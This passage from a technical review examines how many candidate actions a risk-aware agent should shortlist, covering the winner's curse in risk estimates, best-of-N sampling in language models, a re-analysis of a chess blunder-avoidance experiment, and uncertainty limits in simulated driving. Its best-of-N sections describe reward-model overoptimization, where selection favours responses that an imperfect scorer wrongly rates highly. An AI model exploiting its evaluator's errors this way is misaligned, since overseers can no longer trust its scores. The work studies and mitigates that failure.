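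The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, though more slowly than the original paper reported. For true values one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54. At that spacing, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the disappointment is 0.07 and the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time.

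The same thing happens with risks, in the other direction. Suppose every action has a true risk of 0.30 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.10. The lowest of three estimates will average about 0.22, the lowest of five 0.18 and the lowest of ten 0.15. The agent looks safer as K grows, but its true risk stays at 0.30. This matters most if the designer has added an absolute limit. With a limit of 0.20, a single estimate would fall below it 16% of the time, but at least one of five would 58% of the time, so a limit that works for single actions is too lenient for a shortlist.

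However, an action can be riskier than estimated and still be a good choice. In the example with equal risks, the agent loses nothing because no better action was available. If the true risks differ but all come from the same normal distribution, and the estimates have normal errors of the same size, a lower estimate still indicates a lower true risk on average. A longer shortlist then reduces the chosen action's true risk on average, although by less than its estimated risk falls. A larger K does harm only if something else goes wrong, for example if the added actions are riskier to begin with or their estimates are less reliable.

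Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it. In the simplest version,

$$\text{adjusted risk} = w \times \text{estimate} + (1-w) \times \text{average risk}, \qquad w = \frac{V}{V+E},$$

where $V$ is the variance of true risk among comparable actions and $E$ is the variance of the estimate's error. Suppose the average risk is 0.20. A familiar action with an estimate of 0.10 and $w$ = 0.9 gets an adjusted risk of 0.11. A rare action with an estimate of 0.05 and $w$ = 0.4 gets 0.14, so the familiar action is now the better choice.

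If all actions share the same $w$ and the same average, the adjustment doesn't change their order, so the top-K rule makes the same choice. The adjustment still corrects the risk estimates for comparison with an absolute limit. To improve the choice, the designer has to know which estimates are less reliable or which actions are riskier as a group.

### A model in which the best K is in the middle

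An invented example shows how lengthening the shortlist can first lower risk and then raise it. The highest-confidence action, A, has a true risk of 0.24, and the next, B, has a true risk of 0.10. The risk model scores both correctly. Every lower-ranked action has a true risk of 0.50 but an independent 10% chance of being scored safest.

At K = 1 the agent takes A, and at K = 2 it takes B. From then on it keeps B only if the model has scored none of the K − 2 further actions too favourably, which has probability $0.9^{K-2}$. The expected risk for K ≥ 2 is therefore

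$$0.10 \times 0.9^{K-2} + 0.50 \times \left(1 - 0.9^{K-2}\right) = 0.50 - 0.40 \times 0.9^{K-2}.$$

| K | Expected risk with these errors | Risk with an exact model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

At K = 7, the agent is worse off than if it had ignored the risk model and taken A. As K grows further, its risk approaches 0.50.

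In any model, adding one action changes the expected true risk by the probability that the agent switches to it, multiplied by the average difference in true risk between the new choice and the old one when it switches. In this model, going from K = 2 to K = 3 raises the risk by 0.10 × (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.04. Most added actions make no difference because the agent doesn't take them. An added action's true risk matters only when it has the lowest predicted risk.

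Risk falls from K = 1 to K = 2 only if B is safer than A and the risk model predicts this. If A were the safest action, a longer shortlist could not help. The rise after K = 2 depends on the further actions being riskier than B but sometimes having a lower predicted risk. It would disappear if their true risk were 0.10, because taking one by mistake would then be no riskier than taking B. It would also disappear if enough of the actions with the lowest predicted risk were safe. For example, if some further actions are harmless and the model scores them as harmless, switching from B reduces risk on average as long as more than four in five of the actions the agent switches to are harmless.

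How long the expected risk keeps rising depends on whether the risk model's errors are independent. If a shared fault caused the model to misjudge either all the further actions or none of them, the expected risk would be 0.14 at K = 3 and at every larger K. The error rate matters even more. With a 1% chance of error instead of 10%, the expected risk is 0.13 at K = 10 and does not exceed action A's 0.24 until K = 45.

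Assuming a constant error rate probably understates the risk of long shortlists. A policy that imitates recorded behaviour gives low confidence to actions that are rare in the records, and a risk model trained on the same data also has few examples of those actions, so its errors are likely to grow further down the list. The numbers here are invented, so we can't use them to decide, for instance, whether three or five is the better setting for the chess agent.

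### Diminishing returns from more candidates

Early work on large action sets focused mainly on reducing computation. Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces*, built an agent that could choose among a million actions without assessing them all. One network outputs a point in a continuous space, which need not correspond to any available action. The agent finds the k actions nearest to that point, a second network, the critic, estimates the long-run reward of each, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. This method has the structure of the top-K rule, with nearness in place of confidence and estimated reward in place of predicted safety.

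Their lemma describes how much each extra candidate adds. Let $Q$ be the value of the proposed point. Each nearby action has a probability $p$ of being broken, in which case its value is $Q - c$. Otherwise its value is equally likely to lie anywhere between $Q - b$ and $Q + b$, where $b \le c$. The best of k such actions has an expected value of

$$Q + b - p^k(c-b) - \frac{2b}{k+1}\cdot\frac{1-p^{k+1}}{1-p}.$$

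The $p^k$ term is the expected loss from finding only broken actions, and it shrinks exponentially as k grows. The last term shrinks more slowly, roughly as 1/k. With $Q$ = 0, $b$ = 1, $c$ = 5 and $p$ = 0.2, the expected value is −1.00 at k = 1, 0.01 at k = 2, 0.34 at k = 3, 0.58 at k = 5, 0.77 at k = 10 and 0.88 at k = 20. Going from k = 1 to k = 2 adds about nine times as much as going from k = 10 to k = 20.

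The lemma assumes that the critic values every action correctly, so the agent takes a broken action only if all k candidates are broken. Adding candidates never makes this more likely. If the critic sometimes gave broken actions a high value, each extra candidate would also be another chance to pick a broken action, as in the model with A and B.

The k needed varied greatly between experiments. On a pole-balancing task with a million possible forces, k = 1 was enough for a good policy, while k = 5,000 ran so slowly that training didn't converge. k = 1 also worked well on a grid-crossing task with about a million possible 20-step plans, many of them equally good. But with k = 1 the agent learned nothing on a recommendation task with 13,138 items, where some states called for an item that was rarely useful elsewhere. On that task, shortlisting 5% or 10% of the items performed about as well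 as assessing all of them. A short list seems to be enough when the method that produces it already ranks good actions near the top.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested larger numbers of candidates, varying N from 5 to 400 on simulated robot tasks. Errors were harder to avoid in this setting because their method, EMaQ, learns from a fixed set of recorded data and can't try an action to check its estimate. On some data sets performance improved with N, as their theorem predicts. On those that combined data from a half-trained and a fully trained agent, performance tended to fall as N grew, and on others it was erratic. They suggest that a large N makes the agent more likely to sample actions unlike any in the data, some of which have badly wrong estimates. A small N therefore limits the damage, although it wasn't designed as a safety measure.

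In most of these settings, N = 5 was enough to do much better than the imitated behaviour. In one case, choosing the best of five random actions at each step raised a simulated runner's return from 0 to 2,000. In another group of tasks, the best N ranged from 8 for two kitchen tasks to 128 for manipulating a pen. Those figures may be unreliable because they come from picking the best result for each task after the fact, which is open to selection error.

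The choice of imitation model also mattered. Two kinds of model did almost equally well when they acted alone, but EMaQ performed much worse with one of them, and its performance with that model never rose steadily with N. A plausible explanation is that the models differed mainly in their rare actions, which an agent seldom takes when it draws only one action but often finds when it draws a hundred. So a designer can't tell from a policy's performance at K = 1 alone whether it suits a long shortlist.

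### Best-of-N sampling in language models

The largest body of evidence about the number of candidates comes from language models. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to the same prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. If the score is predicted safety, this is the method from the last section in which the agent draws its shortlist at random from the reference policy. A larger N makes the candidates more likely to include rare responses, but it doesn't mean going down a ranking, because the responses are drawn at random.

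*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses how far best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error of the reward model on ordinary responses from the language model. The K × H bound on expected harm from the last section also applies to squared error, with N in place of K, so the mean squared error on the returned responses is at most $N\varepsilon^2$ and the average error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. A reward model that is accurate on ordinary responses can therefore be very inaccurate on the responses that best-of-N selects.

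Against this, a larger N makes it more likely that the list contains a good response. Huang and colleagues measure how hard that is with a coefficient $C$, which is larger when the language model rarely produces what the comparison policy would. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the shortfall is

$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

With $C$ = 5 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, this is 0.53 at N = 10, 0.25 at N = 25, 0.15 at N = 100, 0.21 at N = 400 and 0.50 at N = 2,500. The minimum is at N = 100. If the reward model's error were eight times larger, the best N would fall to 25.

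This is only an upper bound, but Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which the shortfall grows with $\sqrt{N}$. They also prove that in the worst case no choice of N reduces the shortfall below about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the best possible method achieves about $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the shortfall is roughly 0.05 for best-of-N and 0.01 for the best possible method. Best-of-N does worse because N has to be large enough to find good responses but small enough to avoid the ones that the reward model overrates.

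The bound is lower when every correct answer counts the same, as in most mathematics tests, because the term $C/N$ becomes $e^{-N/C}$, which shrinks much faster as $N$ grows. In the example, the best $N$ would be about 27, giving a bound of 0.06. A designer who can tune $N$ well then has less reason to look for another method.

### The pessimistic correction

In Huang and colleagues' method, N sets only the computing budget, and a separate parameter $\beta$ controls how far the system may depart from the language model's ordinary behaviour.

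1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Find the cut-off $\lambda$ at which the average of $\max(\text{score} - \lambda,\, 0)/\beta$ over the responses is 1.
3. Go through a set of draws and accept each with a probability proportional to its score's excess over $\lambda$. Return the first one accepted.

Suppose the language model produces only four responses, all equally likely, with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.55, and the system returns the top two with probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. With $\beta$ = 0.3, the cut-off falls to 0.27, and the system returns the top three with probabilities of 0.53, 0.28 and 0.19. Best-of-N with a large N would return the top response almost every time.

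The correction resembles a quantilizer, except that it favours the higher-scoring options among those it keeps. It can make a response at most about $1/\beta$ times as likely as it ordinarily is, however large N is. A rare response with a mistakenly high score therefore stays fairly rare.

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with the pessimistic method, using a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and 8,192 candidates for each question. With the weakest of their four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.6% compared with a single response, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. So choosing among thousands of candidates need not lower accuracy if the reward model's scores are good enough.

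Across three benchmarks and four reward models, the pessimistic method did better in eight of twelve comparisons, but the reported margins overlapped in all but one. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues used the best $\beta$ for each case and kept N fixed at a very large value. A well-chosen N might have closed much of the gap. The experiments give stronger evidence that a large N can hurt performance than that the pessimistic method is a good remedy.

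### Work from 2026

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute part of the earlier theory. They object to squared error because doubling every score changes it without changing which response wins. They instead measure how often the reward model puts two ordinary responses in the wrong order, and judge the result by how often it beats a response from the original language model. A well-tuned best-of-N is optimal by that standard, and the earlier pessimistic method can be far worse. Measuring ordering errors also suits the top-K rule, which uses only the order of the risks.

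Sriraman and Block agree that too large an N still does harm, and they propose a different limit on rare responses to prevent it. A low rate of wrongly ordered pairs does not prevent this harm by itself. If one response in a thousand is worthless but always gets the top score, and the reward model orders everything else correctly, the model gets only about 0.2% of pairs wrong. Best-of-N still returns a worthless response 1% of the time at N = 10 and 63% of the time at N = 1,000.

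If rare responses cause the problem, one could penalise them directly. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal representation of them. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they use its error to measure unfamiliarity and subtract a multiple of it from each response's score. The top-K rule could likewise add a penalty for unfamiliarity to the predicted risk. Yu, Wu and Block consider the correction of Huang and colleagues too conservative because it discourages unusual responses whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

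On school mathematics problems, accuracy with the plain reward model peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. The penalty also helped on a set of harder reasoning tasks, even though the network that measured unfamiliarity had trained only on mathematics problems. Accuracy on these tasks fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with the plain reward model, and from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response did best, peaking at 22.9% and ending at 22.1%. When the reward model's scores are that poor, choosing typical responses works better, much as an agent with an unreliable risk model does better with a small K.

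Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain why accuracy can rise before it falls. Correct answers may get higher scores on average while the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With few candidates, the higher average usually decides which answer wins. With many, the winner comes from the extreme top of the range, where the more scattered wrong answers dominate. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, the turning point is at roughly

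$$N^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong answers.

The formula is very sensitive to the standard deviations. If the means differ by 1 and the correct answers have a standard deviation of 1, the turning point is near 260 when the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.3 and near 270,000 when it is 1.2. A designer would need very good estimates to set N this way.

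Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, and the scores of wrong answers often varied more. The researchers also tested a rule that estimates the turning point from the scores alone and stops drawing candidates once that point has passed. With a reward model especially prone to the failure, the rule used fewer candidates and improved accuracy on the problems where extra candidates hurt. The rule always draws at least 32 candidates because its approximation is unreliable for small numbers, so it offers little guidance on a shortlist of three or five.

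Another of their results is more useful for very short lists. Suppose each response is correct with probability $p$, and when exactly one of two responses is correct, the reward model scores it higher with probability $r$. Drawing two responses instead of one changes the chance of a correct result by $p(1-p)(2r-1)$, so the second response helps whenever $r > 1/2$.

The top-K rule needs a better risk model than that, because its candidates are not equally likely to be safe. Suppose the most confident action is safe 90% of the time and the next one 60% of the time, independently. Going from K = 1 to K = 2 helps when only the second action is safe and the risk model ranks it as less risky, which has probability 0.1 × 0.6 × $r$, where $r$ is the chance that the model ranks a safe and an unsafe action correctly. It hurts when only the first is safe and the model ranks them incorrectly, which has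 probability 0.9 × 0.4 × (1 − $r$). The benefit exceeds the harm only if $r$ is above about 0.86. The better a policy is at putting safe actions first, the more accurate the risk model must be for a longer shortlist to make the agent safer.

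## The chess experiment: shortlists of three and five moves

Whether a longer shortlist helps depends on how good the particular policy and risk model are, so only an experiment can show whether it does. In the most direct experiment, Rajendran and colleagues had their chess agent play against Stockfish using each of the three rules, with shortlists of three and five moves for the top-K rule.

### Training the two models

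The move model, which supplies the confidences, first learned to predict players' moves in 10,000 games from the online chess site Lichess. Each of these games had a winner. The model then learned from another 5,000 games against Stockfish.

The blunder model, which supplies the predicted risks, was trained on Stockfish's evaluations. A move that lowered the evaluation by at least 100 centipawns counted as a blunder, and Stockfish's top move in the same position counted as safe. The finished agent uses the blunder model's estimates, so it doesn't need to run Stockfish during a game.

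The blunder model was therefore trained only on blunders and the engine's corrections, but most chess moves are neither. A move that loses 40 centipawns, for example, would not appear in the training data, and it is hard to say what risk the model would give it. The model may partly have learned to recognise moves that look like an engine's, rather than blunders.

The labels also make the size of the predicted risks doubtful. If the training data contained one correction for each blunder, half of the examples would be blunders, but only about 26% of the policy's favourite moves are blunders in play. Adjusting for this with Bayes' rule lowers a predicted risk of 0.30 to about 0.13, so a limit of 0.3 in the threshold rule would be much stricter than it looks. The top-K rule would be unaffected because it uses only the order of the risks.

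### The other agents

Rajendran and colleagues compared their three rules with several simpler agents. The greedy agent always plays the move with the highest confidence, which is the top-K rule with K = 1. Two others pick at random from the three or five highest-confidence moves, without using the blunder model. Other agents sample more widely from the legal moves.

Action pruning removes the moves that a safety filter classifies as dangerous and picks at random from the rest. The threshold rule removes moves in the same way but then picks the remaining move with the highest confidence.

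Zhang and Cho introduced the SafeDAgger method in 2016 for self-driving cars. A second network predicts when the learner is likely to deviate from what an expert would do, and the expert then takes over. In the chess experiment, the expert is Stockfish, and Rajendran and colleagues combined SafeDAgger with both greedy and top-K choice.

SafeDAgger with greedy choice had a blunder rate of 0.245, compared with 0.263 for the plain greedy agent. This is a surprisingly small improvement for an agent with access to Stockfish. Handing a random 7% of moves to Stockfish would have achieved as much, since Stockfish hardly ever blunders by its own evaluation. Either the agent seldom asked for help or it could not ask during the evaluation games, so this baseline is probably weaker than a reader would expect from its name.

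### Results

Each agent played 100 evaluation games against Stockfish. Rajendran and colleagues report the blunder rate, the share of good moves (a stricter standard than not being a blunder), the median centipawn drop per move, and the exploration ratio. The results for their own rules are below, with 95% confidence intervals for the two measures that matter most here.

| Rule | Blunder rate | Good-move rate | Median centipawn drop | Exploration ratio |
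|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, δ = 0.3 | 0.241 ± 0.010 | 0.60 | 24.4 ± 2.8 | 0.34 |
| Top-3 | 0.241 ± 0.012 | 0.60 | 26.2 ± 2.4 | 0.30 |
| Top-5 | 0.253 ± 0.013 | 0.60 | 34.8 ± 2.5 | 0.41 |
| Weighted, α = 0.6 | 0.243 ± 0.014 | 0.54 | 43.9 ± 3.5 | 0.12 |

All of these agents play badly. With a blunder rate of 0.24, an agent has about a 6% chance of playing ten moves without a blunder, if blunders are independent. Duolingo, which teaches chess, says a strong amateur's average loss in a game is typically below 30 centipawns and a top grandmaster's is below 10. The medians in the table are not comparable with these averages, even where they look similar to the amateur's figure. If a quarter of an agent's moves lose at least 100 centipawns, its average loss is at least 25 even if every other move is perfect, and in practice much higher.

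The low standard of play limits how far the results apply to better agents. A stronger policy needs a more accurate risk model, so a blunder model that improves this policy might make a strong player's policy worse.

### K = 3 against K = 5

The blunder rates of the top-3 and top-5 rules differ by 0.012. If we treat the two sets of games as independent, the 95% interval for this difference is ±0.017, so the data are compatible with the top-5 rule being somewhat worse, no different or slightly better. Detecting a true difference of this size with 80% probability would take about 450 games per agent.

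The centipawn drop is 8.6 higher at K = 5, with an interval of ±3.4, so the longer shortlist clearly lowers the quality of the typical move. The good-move rate hardly changes, at 59.9% and 59.8%. Since more than half of the moves count as good in both cases, the typical move is presumably still good at K = 5, just slightly less so. The increase in centipawn drop seems to consist of many small losses.

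The top-3 rule and the threshold rule are indistinguishable on blunders, and their centipawn drops differ by only 1.8, well within the margin of error. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer either rule at these settings.

The experiment gives a reason to prefer both shortlist rules to the weighted rule, which blunders about as often but has a centipawn drop 18 points higher than the top-3 rule's. A plausible explanation is that the weighted rule can choose any legal move. Suppose the policy's top move has a confidence of only 0.15 and a predicted risk of 0.30, while an obscure move has a confidence of 0.01 and a predicted risk of 0.05. With α = 0.6, the top move scores 0.370 and the obscure move 0.386, so the weighted rule plays the obscure move. That move would probably not be on the top-3 shortlist. This comparison is the best evidence in the study that restricting the choice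 to a few plausible moves is useful in itself.

### How much the risk model contributes

Rajendran and colleagues emphasise that their agents blunder less than others with similar exploration ratios. But the top-K agents without a risk model choose at random from the shortlist, so the comparison adds the risk model and removes the randomness at the same time.

| K | Random choice from the shortlist | Lowest predicted risk |
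|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| 3 | 0.283 | 0.241 |
| 5 | 0.286 | 0.253 |

At K = 3, the blunder rate is 0.042 lower than with random choice. Greedy play, which always picks the most confident move and needs no risk model, would achieve almost half of this reduction. The remaining 0.022 is the improvement over greedy play, or about one fewer blunder in every 45 moves. If both rates have intervals of about ±0.012, the interval for their difference is about ±0.017, so the improvement is probably real but could be very small.

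At K = 5, the rate falls by 0.033, and more than two thirds of that comes from removing randomness. The remaining advantage over greedy play is only 0.010, and the greedy agent's rate lies inside the top-5 rule's interval. So this experiment does not clearly show that a shortlist of five with a risk model is safer than no risk model.

The reported significance tests don't settle this. In one, Rajendran and colleagues found a significant difference (p < 0.05) between the top-5 rule and SafeDAgger with a shortlist of five. But that SafeDAgger agent's blunder rate was 0.288, about the same as for random choice from five moves, so it probably also chose at random. Their other test compared the threshold rule with SafeDAgger with greedy choice, and neither of those agents picks at random. The blunder rates were 0.241 and 0.245, and the difference was not significant.

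The random agents' blunder rates also indicate how risky the policy's lower choices are. If the top three moves average 0.283 and the first has a rate of 0.263, the second and third must average about 0.293. The same calculation for five moves gives about 0.29 for the fourth and fifth. These are rough estimates, since the agents played different games and sometimes had fewer than five legal moves, but they suggest that the policy's fifth choice is hardly more likely to be a blunder than its second.

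When the candidates are about equally safe, a longer shortlist should help as long as the risk model beats chance. The apparent rise from K = 3 to K = 5 is therefore either noise or a sign that the blunder model does worse on fourth and fifth choices, which are probably rarer in the training data.

### What the exploration ratio counts

The paper's main claim is that the agent can explore several times as much without blundering more. The exploration ratio rises from 0.11 for SafeDAgger with greedy choice to 0.41 for the top-5 rule, while the blunder rate rises only from 0.245 to 0.253.

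The ratio describes the range of moves tried by an agent that picks at random from five moves. It doesn't do this for the top-5 rule, which considers five moves but tries only one. Comparing the two at the same ratio therefore compares an agent that tries different moves with one that doesn't.

The ratio is also computed inconsistently across the rules. The weighted rule scores every legal move, so its ratio should be 1 by the standard applied to the top-K rule, but the reported ratio is 0.12, about the same as for an agent that considers a single move. If the top-K rule's ratio were also based only on the move it plays, most of its apparent advantage in exploration would disappear.

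The reported ratios, 0.30 for a shortlist of three moves and 0.41 for five, are also higher than one would expect from the length of the shortlist. Stockfish's documentation gives 20 to 40 as the usual number of legal moves. With 25 legal moves, the ratios would be 0.12 and 0.20. The reported values are probably higher because the measure averages the ratio over all moves in a game, so positions with few legal moves raise it considerably. When a player has only three legal moves, for example, the ratio is 1 under either setting.

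For instance, if 14% of positions had three or fewer legal moves and the others had 16, the average ratios would be 0.30 at K = 3 and 0.41 at K = 5, which match the reported figures. This mixture is plausible because a weak agent playing Stockfish is often in check and has few pieces left. But then an agent's exploration ratio can rise when it is losing, because it has fewer legal moves.

A fairer test of safe exploration would have the agent sample moves from its shortlist, favouring safer ones, and compare it with a random agent that tries an equally wide range of moves. It would also check whether the agent that tried more moves played better after further training. Without such a test, the results support only the claim that considering up to five moves did not noticeably increase blunders.

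### When the shortlist contains every move

When α = 0, the weighted rule ignores confidence and plays the legal move with the lowest predicted risk, as the top-K rule does when K includes every legal move. When α = 1, it plays the move with the highest confidence, as the top-K rule does when K = 1. Rajendran and colleagues plot results for α from 0 to 1, so their plot also covers both extremes of K.

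As α falls from 1 to 0, the blunder rate falls from about 26% to about 21%, and the median centipawn drop rises from about 30 to about 50. Together with the earlier results, this gives blunder rates of roughly 26%, 24%, 25% and 21% for K = 1, 3, 5 and all.

The simplest explanation is that the rise at K = 5 is noise and that blunders become gradually rarer as K grows. In that case, the experiment shows that longer shortlists reduce move quality, with the median drop going from 26 at K = 3 to 35 at K = 5 and about 50 at K = all, but not that a risk model's errors eventually make them more dangerous. The blunder rate may really rise after K = 3 and fall again beyond K = 5, but nothing in the experiment explains why it would. Intermediate values of α can't settle the question because they don't correspond to any particular K.

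The result for K = all also shows how weak the blunder model is. The move Stockfish would play is never a blunder by Stockfish's evaluation, so an exact risk model that could choose from all legal moves would never blunder. This model still blunders on about one move in five, so a better one could reduce blunders much more than any change in K has done here.

The lower blunder rate at K = all does not show that it is the safest setting. A median drop of 50 centipawns means that the agent typically loses at least half a pawn on half of its moves. Four moves that each lose 50 centipawns together lose as much as one two-pawn blunder, but none of them counts as a blunder. The lower rate may partly reflect harm spread over many moves, each below the limit.

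The significance of the 100-centipawn limit also depends on the position. According to Stockfish's documentation, an advantage of 100 centipawns now corresponds to a 50% chance of winning when the engine plays itself, while a level position is almost certain to end in a draw. Losing 100 centipawns from a level position is therefore serious at that standard of play, but it matters much less when the game is already lost.

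The forum post *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* quotes a formula that Lichess uses to convert an evaluation into a winning chance:

$$\text{Win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}},$$

where $c$ is the player's advantage in centipawns. By this formula, going from 0 to −100 reduces the winning chance from 50% to 41%. Going from −800 to −900 reduces it from 5.0% to 3.5%, yet both moves count equally as blunders. Agents this weak presumably spend much of each game in lost positions against Stockfish, so many of their recorded blunders may have changed little. Duolingo likewise warns that the size of the centipawn loss is not a reliable way to identify blunders.

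Measuring risk as the drop in the chance of winning would avoid this problem. It might also change which K looks best, because the current measure gives an agent as much credit for avoiding further losses in hopeless positions as for avoiding bad positions earlier in the game.

### Ambiguous positions

Rajendran and colleagues suggest that the top-K rule makes an agent more robust in ambiguous states, but they don't test this. Every reported result is an average over all positions, whether the policy strongly favoured one move or spread its confidence over ten.

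The risk model could lower the overall blunder rate while raising it in ambiguous positions. Suppose that 10% of positions are ambiguous and that the model raises the blunder rate there from 0.45 to 0.50. If it lowers the rate in the other positions from 0.242 to 0.212, the overall rate still falls from 0.263 to 0.241, as in the experiment. The 10% share and the separate rates for the two groups are invented, but they are consistent with the published averages.

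The master's thesis *Sample Efficient Game Strategy Through Active Demonstrations* (Rajamäe, 2026) shows why this is a real possibility. Rajamäe trained chess agents in which a policy suggests moves and a search looks ahead to estimate their value. The thesis measured uncertainty by how much outcomes varied among the continuations that the search explored after its chosen move. Each of four agents played 1,000 games against itself, and in every position Stockfish scored both the move that the search chose and the move that the policy ranked highest.

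Mistakes were concentrated in the uncertain positions. For all four agents, the move that the search chose in the second step lost more centipawns there than the policy's favourite. Rajamäe attributes this to the value estimates, which largely determined the choice in these positions and left the policy with little influence.

The top-K rule has the same structure as a search for winning moves, and once the shortlist is fixed, the second model alone determines which move is played. The comparison is limited because a blunder model differs from such a search, and varying outcomes are only one sign of an ambiguous state. If the blunder model is also least reliable in uncertain positions, the agent would do better with a smaller K there, which is the opposite of what the robustness claim implies.

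### What a full sweep of K would add

Three shortlist lengths and a rough reading for K = all are too few to find the best K. No one appears to have replicated the study. A machine-learning conference accepted the paper in 2025, and the March 2026 preprint is still in its first version.

*Reinforcement Learning for Fog of War Chess with Action Space Pruning* (Hashemian, Liu and Sethuraman, 2026), a student project from a Stanford course, varied the length of the shortlist in a form of chess where players see only the squares that their own pieces occupy or attack. A policy shortlists k moves, for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 10, and a short search picks one of them. The students trained one policy with an extra reward for revealing hidden squares, which made its ranking of moves worse. Its share of games won rose from 7.1% at k = 1 to 33.3% at k = 10. The students report that k made much less difference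 with an ordinary policy.

This fits the idea that a longer shortlist helps most when the first ranking is poor, but the result comes from a single training run. The nearly flat curve is also hard to reconcile with the ordinary policy's other win rates. At k = 1 the shortlist has only one move, so the policy should win as often with the search as without it. It won 14.0% of games without the search and 39.7% with it at k = 10.

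In ordinary chess, a researcher could test every shortlist length K on one set of positions instead of playing separate games for each. They could take 10,000 positions, record the confidence and predicted risk of every legal move, and have Stockfish evaluate the position after each move. With about 25 legal moves per position, this would take about 250,000 evaluations. The same data would give the result for every K because each shortlist contains all the shorter ones. Using identical positions for every K would also remove much of the noise from the comparison.

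Such data would show whether the blunder rate really rises between K = 3 and K = 5, and whether the risk model becomes less accurate further down the list. The researcher could also separate positions where the policy strongly favours one move from those where it doesn't, and positions similar to the training games from unfamiliar ones. If the best K differed between these groups, that would be a reason to let K vary from move to move.

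The most promising settings would still need to be tested in full games, because each move also affects which positions the agent faces later. Those games should begin from varied positions, since two agents that always choose the same move in the same position would otherwise repeat a single game. Hashemian and colleagues began each of their games with four random half-moves for this reason.

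## Simulation experiments: unfamiliar states and unseen actions

The chess results are averages over all positions, so they don't show what happens when the models have seen nothing like the current state, or have never seen anyone take a particular action. Experiments in simulated driving, video games, image recognition and medicine come closer to testing these cases. None of them uses the top-K rule, but they restrict the agent's choice in related ways, and several give it a cautious option for when the ordinary ones look too uncertain.

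### Disagreement between networks

*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) describes an early example, in which a simulated self-driving car was trained to cross intersections with up to four other vehicles. Four times a second, the car chooses among six actions: drive on as if the road were empty, give way, or follow one of the four vehicles. It earns a reward of 1 for getting across and −1 for a collision, with small deductions for jerky driving.

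The researchers trained ten networks to estimate the long-run value of each action. Each network started from different random settings and learned from a different random half of the car's experience. Each also contained a fixed random component, which training could only compensate for in situations that the data covered. The ten estimates therefore tend to agree in familiar situations and to differ in unfamiliar ones. Hoel and colleagues measure the disagreement with the coefficient of variation,

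$$c_v = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the ten estimates}}{\text{mean of the ten estimates}}.$$

If the estimates for an action average 0.80, a standard deviation of 0.04 gives a coefficient of variation of 0.05, and a standard deviation of 0.24 gives 0.30. The agent excludes every action with a coefficient above 0.2 and takes the remaining action with the highest mean value. If no action remains, it takes a fallback action: giving way with a braking limit of 10 m/s² instead of the usual 5 m/s².

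This is a threshold rule that uses disagreement between networks instead of predicted risk. Agreement between networks is also a kind of confidence, but it indicates how well the agent knows an action's value, whereas a policy's confidence indicates how strongly it favours the action. A policy can strongly favour an action whose value is very uncertain.

In 100 test episodes that resembled its training, the trained agent had occasional collisions without the limit and none with it. Before one of the collisions, the disagreement rose sharply while the car was failing to brake, and the limit made it brake in time. No collisions in 100 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Hoel and colleagues also chose the limit by looking at the test episodes, in which 99% of the chosen actions had a coefficient below 0.15.

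The tests outside the training distribution are more informative. During training, the other vehicles aimed for speeds between 8 and 12 m/s. In these tests, they all drove at the same set speed, which the researchers varied from 10 to 20 m/s. The limit prevented most of the collisions, and the agent used the fallback in more episodes as the speed rose. In one case, a vehicle approached at 20 m/s and the estimates wrongly implied that the car would get across first. With the limit in force, the disagreement exceeded 0.2 for every action just as the car had to brake, and the car stopped.

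The timing of the warning matters as much as the fallback. A car moving at 10 m/s needs about 10 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², or 5 metres if it brakes at 10 m/s². If the networks begin to disagree only in the last 5 metres, giving way can't prevent the collision. The simulation also makes hard braking look safer than it is, because all the other vehicles are on the crossing roads and none can hit the car from behind.

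The study compares a limit of 0.2 with no limit, so it doesn't show how strict the limit should be. Hoel and colleagues leave finding a systematic way to set it for future work. The average coefficient of the chosen actions was about 0.04, so a limit near that value would exclude many ordinary actions and the car would keep braking unnecessarily.

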